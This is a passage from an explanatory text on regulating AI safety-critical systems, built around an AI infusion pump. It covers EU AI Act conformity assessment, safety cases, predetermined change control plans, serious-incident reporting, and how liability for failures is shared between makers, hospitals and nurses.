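In the instructions, the maker must tell the hospital how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate, which uses could create risks, what oversight it needs and which changes are already planned. For the pump, the maker should state that a held dose lasts 900 seconds, which the hospital must know to plan its night staffing, and that nobody knows how long a held dose is safe for a bleeding patient.

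Under Article 43(3) of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, the pump's maker follows the procedure in medical device law and doesn't need a separate AI approval. The assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements and the maker's quality management. The assessor is a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised for this work. Where necessary, it can inspect the training and test data, demand more tests or run its own. If nothing else settles a question, it can examine the trained model. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the maker has to retrain the model before applying again.

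Whether a third party must be involved depends mainly on the product law:

- **The pump** always needs a notified body because of its risk class.
- **Some other products**, such as many toys, don't need one if the maker applies harmonised standards. The maker keeps this option when it adds high-risk AI, but only if it also applies standards or Commission specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Since most of those standards are unfinished, few makers could use the option today.
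- **AI safety components in electricity supply** come under Annex III, and their makers assess themselves.

The last rule is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a failure in the electricity supply can endanger far more people than a failed pump.

Makers may also have to wait for an assessor. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements take effect for devices. A maker should ask its notified body well before then whether the body plans to seek designation.

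### Auditing the manufacturer as well as the vehicle

The UN's 2026 driving rules require a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the rules' approach as "safety assurance", in contrast to explicit performance metrics. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, which is its set of processes for finding hazards, making safety decisions and learning from events. It must then show that its vehicle doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. According to Connected Automated Driving, vehicles must also carry data recorders.

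This approach suits automated driving because no list of tests could cover every situation on the road. It also gives authorities a reason to look at how a company handles bad news, which a track test can't reveal. But a company with orderly processes may still build a poor fallback. To guard against this, auditors can choose a hazard themselves and trace it from the first meeting about it to the behaviour of the finished vehicle.

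Regulators are still working out the details. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document dated 13 November 2026 that covers, among other things, evidence and the structure of the safety case. It also reports that in October the European Commission proposed amendments that would harmonise the audits and require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Such a plan could have helped Waymo during the San Francisco power cut.

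### What reopens the case

A safety case describes one version of a product, with particular users, at a particular time. FDA advises makers to maintain it throughout the pump's life, and any of these events should reopen it:

| Event | What it puts in doubt | What the maker does |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | How the controller doses, and whether the monitor still catches its errors | Repeats the fault and patient tests on that version |
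| New users or patients | The takeover trial or the 900 seconds | Tests the new group before sales to it begin |
| An incident or near miss | Any claim that the event contradicts | Finds the cause, adds it to the fault list and retests |
| Drift, such as a gradual change in how doctors treat low blood pressure | Whether the training records still resemble current patients | Compares results month by month and limits the AI if they worsen |

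Drift is the easiest to miss because nobody decides to change anything. The pump's performance can get steadily worse while its software remains identical to the approved version.

For deliberate changes, the AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the maker didn't plan in the original assessment and that affects the product's compliance or intended purpose. A maker can therefore avoid repeated assessments by including its planned updates in the original one. A hospital could also trigger the rule by modifying the pump to treat children. It could then become the legal provider of the altered system and take on the maker's duties.

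In the United States, FDA offers makers a similar arrangement, the predetermined change control plan. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* lists its three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their risks. The plan is voluntary, and once FDA has authorised it, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application each time.

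The pump's plan could cover yearly retraining on new records from the same kind of patient. Before each release, the maker would repeat the fault and patient tests, then let the new version propose doses for four weeks without acting on them. The plan shouldn't cover a higher dose cap, a new drug or a redesigned alarm screen, because each would change the job of the monitor or the nurse.

Repeated updates also weaken a statistical test. A version that is exactly at the 99% limit has a 5% chance of passing the test with 299 faults. If the maker tries ten such versions and releases whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. To keep the overall chance near 5%, each version would have to pass a test of 528 faults with no misses. The plan should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and require the maker to record every failure.

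### Reporting serious incidents

The AI Act generally gives makers 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. For medical devices, though, Article 73(10) limits AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights. The pump's maker reports deaths and injuries under medical device law, which also generally allows 15 days, or 10 for a death.

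Hospitals also have duties under Article 26. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the maker, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Near misses are useful because they are far more common than deaths. The AI Act's definition covers only incidents that cause actual harm, whereas medical device law also covers those that might have caused serious harm. Htin proposes that organisations using AI report near misses to a central database, so that every maker learns of a failure in one hospital. A nurse taking control of the pump 20 seconds before it would have caused harm would be an obvious case to include.

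Until the authorities know about an incident, the AI Act forbids the maker to alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation. A maker that updates pumps over the network could easily break a rule like this by sending out a fix the same evening. It should first copy the logs and the exact model version from the affected pump. The Act's minimum period for keeping logs is only six months, which is too short if a patient makes a claim two years later.

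### Who answers for a failure

After an accident, people tend to blame whoever was nearest the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human overseer takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its maker.

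Htin applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. Htin argues that people who passively monitor a reliable system will predictably become distracted, so a law that relies on their constant attention requires something they can't do.

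There are still good reasons to hold a named person responsible. Someone must be able to stop the machine without waiting for a committee, and a person who will have to answer for the result has a reason to train and stay alert. If nobody is responsible, the hospital and the maker can blame each other. The Uber driver's job included watching the road, so the driver may be at fault for being distracted even if the distraction was predictable.

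Elish's argument is strongest where the person couldn't have prevented the harm. A nurse who ignores a clear alarm on a quiet ward has failed to do the job, but missing internal bleeding while the screen shows a normal pressure isn't such a failure, even if hospital policy puts the nurse in charge. The records from the pump's trials help tell these cases apart because they show what ordinary nurses could do with the same time and information.

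Htin would place more of the duty on companies through negligence law. Under a test associated with the American judge Learned Hand, a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

The separate battery for the pump's monitor and alarm cuts the yearly chance of a harmful shared failure by 0.009. If such a failure costs €1 million and the battery costs €100 a year, the maker can avoid €9,000 in expected yearly losses for €100, so leaving the battery out is negligent. The same test doesn't require a nurse to check all 1,440 doses in a shift, because no nurse could do it. The formula depends on a sound estimate of P, the probability of harm, so a maker that never tested its human safeguard can't show that it took reasonable care.

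The EU's new Product Liability Directive shifts more of the cost to makers. According to Bauer, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. The directive expressly treats software as a product. An injured patient has to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can rebut this presumption. Htin goes too far in suggesting that complexity alone is enough to establish it.

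The directive also keeps an older rule that when a defect and a third party's mistake together cause harm, the mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient. The pump's maker therefore can't pay less by proving that the nurse overseeing the pump reacted slowly, although national law may let the maker recover part of the money from the hospital.

This only partly protects nurses. The directive covers compensation from makers and other businesses in the supply chain, so a nurse can still face a disciplinary hearing or a prosecution. Patients who sue the hospital for negligence can't rely on the directive's presumptions. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier to prove, but the European Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, as Bauer notes.

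A maker may still argue that the pump wasn't defective because a nurse was supposed to catch the error. The court would then ask whether nurses can catch such errors. Since the court can order disclosure, the patient's lawyers may read the safety case, including the column of doubts. A maker that left this column empty, as some will be tempted to do, would find that hard to explain after an accident that an outsider could have predicted.
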